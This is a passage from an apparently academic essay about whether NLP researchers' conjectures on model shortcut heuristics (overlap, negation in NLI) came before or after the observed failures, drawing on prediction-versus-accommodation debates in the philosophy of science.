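Researchers write a paper's introduction after they know the results, and they usually arrange their reasons in the order that is easiest to follow. Dasgupta and colleagues describe InferSent's errors first and the statistics from SNLI second. If they had reversed that order, the same experiments would seem to have started from the training environment. McCoy and Linzen are just as open that their negation conjecture came from "closer inspection" of the results. Papers that don't describe the order in which the ideas arose probably make the environment look more important than it was.

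Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, discuss a scientist who falsely claims to have predicted data she already had. They quote the philosopher Michael Gardner, who compares this to fabricating results. Writing an introduction as if the conjecture came before the failures is much less serious, and often nobody on the team remembers who thought of what first. But it misleads readers in the same way if they want to know whether training data can be used to predict failures.

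Unpublished work distorts the count in the other direction. Suppose researchers form ten conjectures of each kind. Three of the environment-first conjectures are right, and only those three are published, because researchers seldom publish a test that the model passes. Nine of the failure-first conjectures are published, because those researchers already have a failure to report. A reader would then find three environment-first conjectures and nine failure-first ones, and would also get the impression that environment-first conjectures are always right.

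Some wrong guesses do get published, usually in papers with other results to report. Examples include Linzen and colleagues' guess about a shortcut, Poliak and colleagues' guess about the DPR dataset, and the guess in the HANS paper about which architecture would adopt which heuristic. It is impossible to say how many more were never published.

The sample is also narrow. Five of the ten named conjectures concern NLI, where cues are unusually easy to count. Four of the ten come from papers that Thomas McCoy or Tal Linzen co-authored, and both have a background in cognitive science, where it is normal to derive predictions from a theory or from what a learner has experienced. Of the other six, two were traced to the training environment, three to failures already seen, and one was mixed.

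### Does it matter which came first?

Philosophers of science have argued about a more general version of this question since the nineteenth century. They distinguish prediction from accommodation. *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (Dellsén, 2025) defines a hypothesis as accommodating data if someone designed it to fit them, and as predicting data if it fits them without having been designed to. A failure-first conjecture accommodates the errors that suggested it, while an environment-first conjecture accommodates facts about the training data and predicts the errors.

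Many people feel that a successful prediction is better evidence than an explanation fitted to known results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a thought experiment by Patrick Maher that shows why. One person watches 99 coin flips, repeats the results and says the next flip will be heads. Another writes down all 100 results in advance, also ending with heads, and gets the first 99 right. The second person is much more believable about the last flip, because the chance of guessing 99 flips correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so that person almost certainly has some way of knowing the results.

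The timing may not matter, though. The economist John Maynard Keynes called the special value of prediction "altogether imaginary". In his view, people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and the extra support comes from that reason. In the Bayesian formula from the discussion of failed tests, such a reason would raise the pre-test odds that a model uses the heuristic. The test result would then multiply those odds by the same factor no matter when anyone thought of the conjecture.

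On this view, the MNLI counts in the HANS paper support the overlap conjecture equally well whether McCoy and colleagues made them before or after hearing about InferSent's errors. This seems right for the heuristic itself. But the order matters for judging whether people can pick out the right statistic before they know what went wrong. A dataset has a huge number of statistics, so it is easy to find one that fits a failure already seen.

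### The risk of fitting errors too closely

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, explain the advantage of prediction in terms familiar from machine learning. A theory with enough adjustable parts can fit the noise in the data along with the pattern, and it will then do badly on new data. Someone who builds a theory around all the available data can make this mistake without noticing. Building it from part of the data and then successfully predicting the rest provides evidence that the theory has not been overfitted.

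They illustrate this with two imaginary scientists, Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator, who end up with the same data. Penny proposed her theory after seeing only some of them and predicted the rest accurately, while Annie saw everything first. If we know nothing else about the theories, Penny's is the better bet. But if we can examine both theories, we can score them directly, for example with the Akaike information criterion:

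score = log p(data | best-fitting version of the theory) − *k*

Here *k* is the number of adjustable parameters. A theory's score rises as it fits the data better and falls as *k* increases. Once we know the fit and *k*, it no longer matters whether the theory came before or after the data. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when nothing guards against overfitting.

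Dasgupta and colleagues used three types of sentence pair to test InferSent and proposed three heuristics, roughly one for each type. With that much freedom, they could have explained almost any set of errors. They also noticed that on the "not" pairs, InferSent labelled true contradictions as entailments more often than it did true entailments. They tentatively suggested a further heuristic about word order to explain this, but left it for future work because there were too many possible word orders to check against SNLI.

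The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes a related point by the philosopher John Worrall. Scientists often use data to fill in a detail that a general theory leaves open. Those data support the detailed version only if there is independent evidence for the general theory. Here, the general theory would be that NLI models rely on surface cues that work in their training data, and the open detail is which cues. InferSent's errors pointed to overlap as one, but support for the general theory has to come from elsewhere, such as SNLI's statistics or the success of retraining on new examples.

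A search through many possible cues needs care. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, holds that a hypothesis is supported when it passes a severe test, one that it would probably fail if it were false. One of her examples is a study that compared many experiences in infancy, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail biting. It made so many comparisons that some strong correlations were likely to turn up by chance. UNMASK has the same problem with its 625 candidate patterns, so its later checks on held-back data and edited examples are important.

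Accommodation has at least one advantage, which Dellsén points out: researchers who collected their data before they had a hypothesis had no reason to manipulate the data in its favor. This applies to InferSent's errors, since the Comparisons set wasn't designed to expose an overlap heuristic. Researchers who write test sentences after forming a conjecture can more easily choose sentences that will give the result they expect, even without meaning to. Templates, human controls and matched support cases reduce this risk.

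### Risky predictions from old failures

A failure-first conjecture is made to fit the errors that inspired it, but it can still make risky predictions about new examples. Karl Popper called a prediction risky if someone who didn't believe the theory would expect it to fail. HANS tested one. Without the overlap conjecture, it would have been reasonable to expect a model with 84% accuracy on MNLI to do at least as well as chance on short sentences about lawyers and actors, but the conjecture predicted scores near zero. The model, the training set and most of the grammatical constructions were different from those in the InferSent study, so InferSent's earlier failure didn't guarantee the result.

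Two of the papers in the count make it possible to measure how well a suspicion carries over to new models. Jia and Liang used four systems while developing their method and then ran the finished version on twelve others. Naik and colleagues read the errors of one model, by Nie and Bansal, and then tested three other leading models as well. The table shows how far average scores fell:

| Test | Models used to develop it | Other models |
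|---|---|---|
| Misleading sentence (SQuAD) | 44 points | 37 points |
| Word overlap (MNLI) | 27 points | 18 points |
| Negation (MNLI) | 35 points | 22 points |
| Length mismatch (MNLI) | 26 points | 15 points |
| Spelling (MNLI) | 23 points | 7 points |

The first row is in F1 points and the others are in percentage points of accuracy. The other models also got worse in every row, so the weaknesses weren't limited to the systems used in development. But their drops were always smaller, which is consistent with overfitting, since a test based on one model's errors partly measures that model's quirks. The gap is largest for spelling, where most of the original drop didn't carry over.

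The comparison is imperfect because Nie and Bansal's model may have been more fragile than the other three, and so would have done worst on almost any stress test. It did better than two of them on the antonymy test, however, so it wasn't the most fragile in every respect. All the systems in each comparison had also learned from the same dataset, so the results are weak evidence about models trained on something else.

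A lower score is also a fairly weak prediction, since almost any strange addition to a sentence might cause one. Predicting which wrong answer a model will give is riskier. On the negation stress test of Naik and colleagues, accuracy fell, as the conjecture drawn from earlier failures had predicted. But that conjecture also implied that the models would wrongly answer "contradiction" more often, and they did not.
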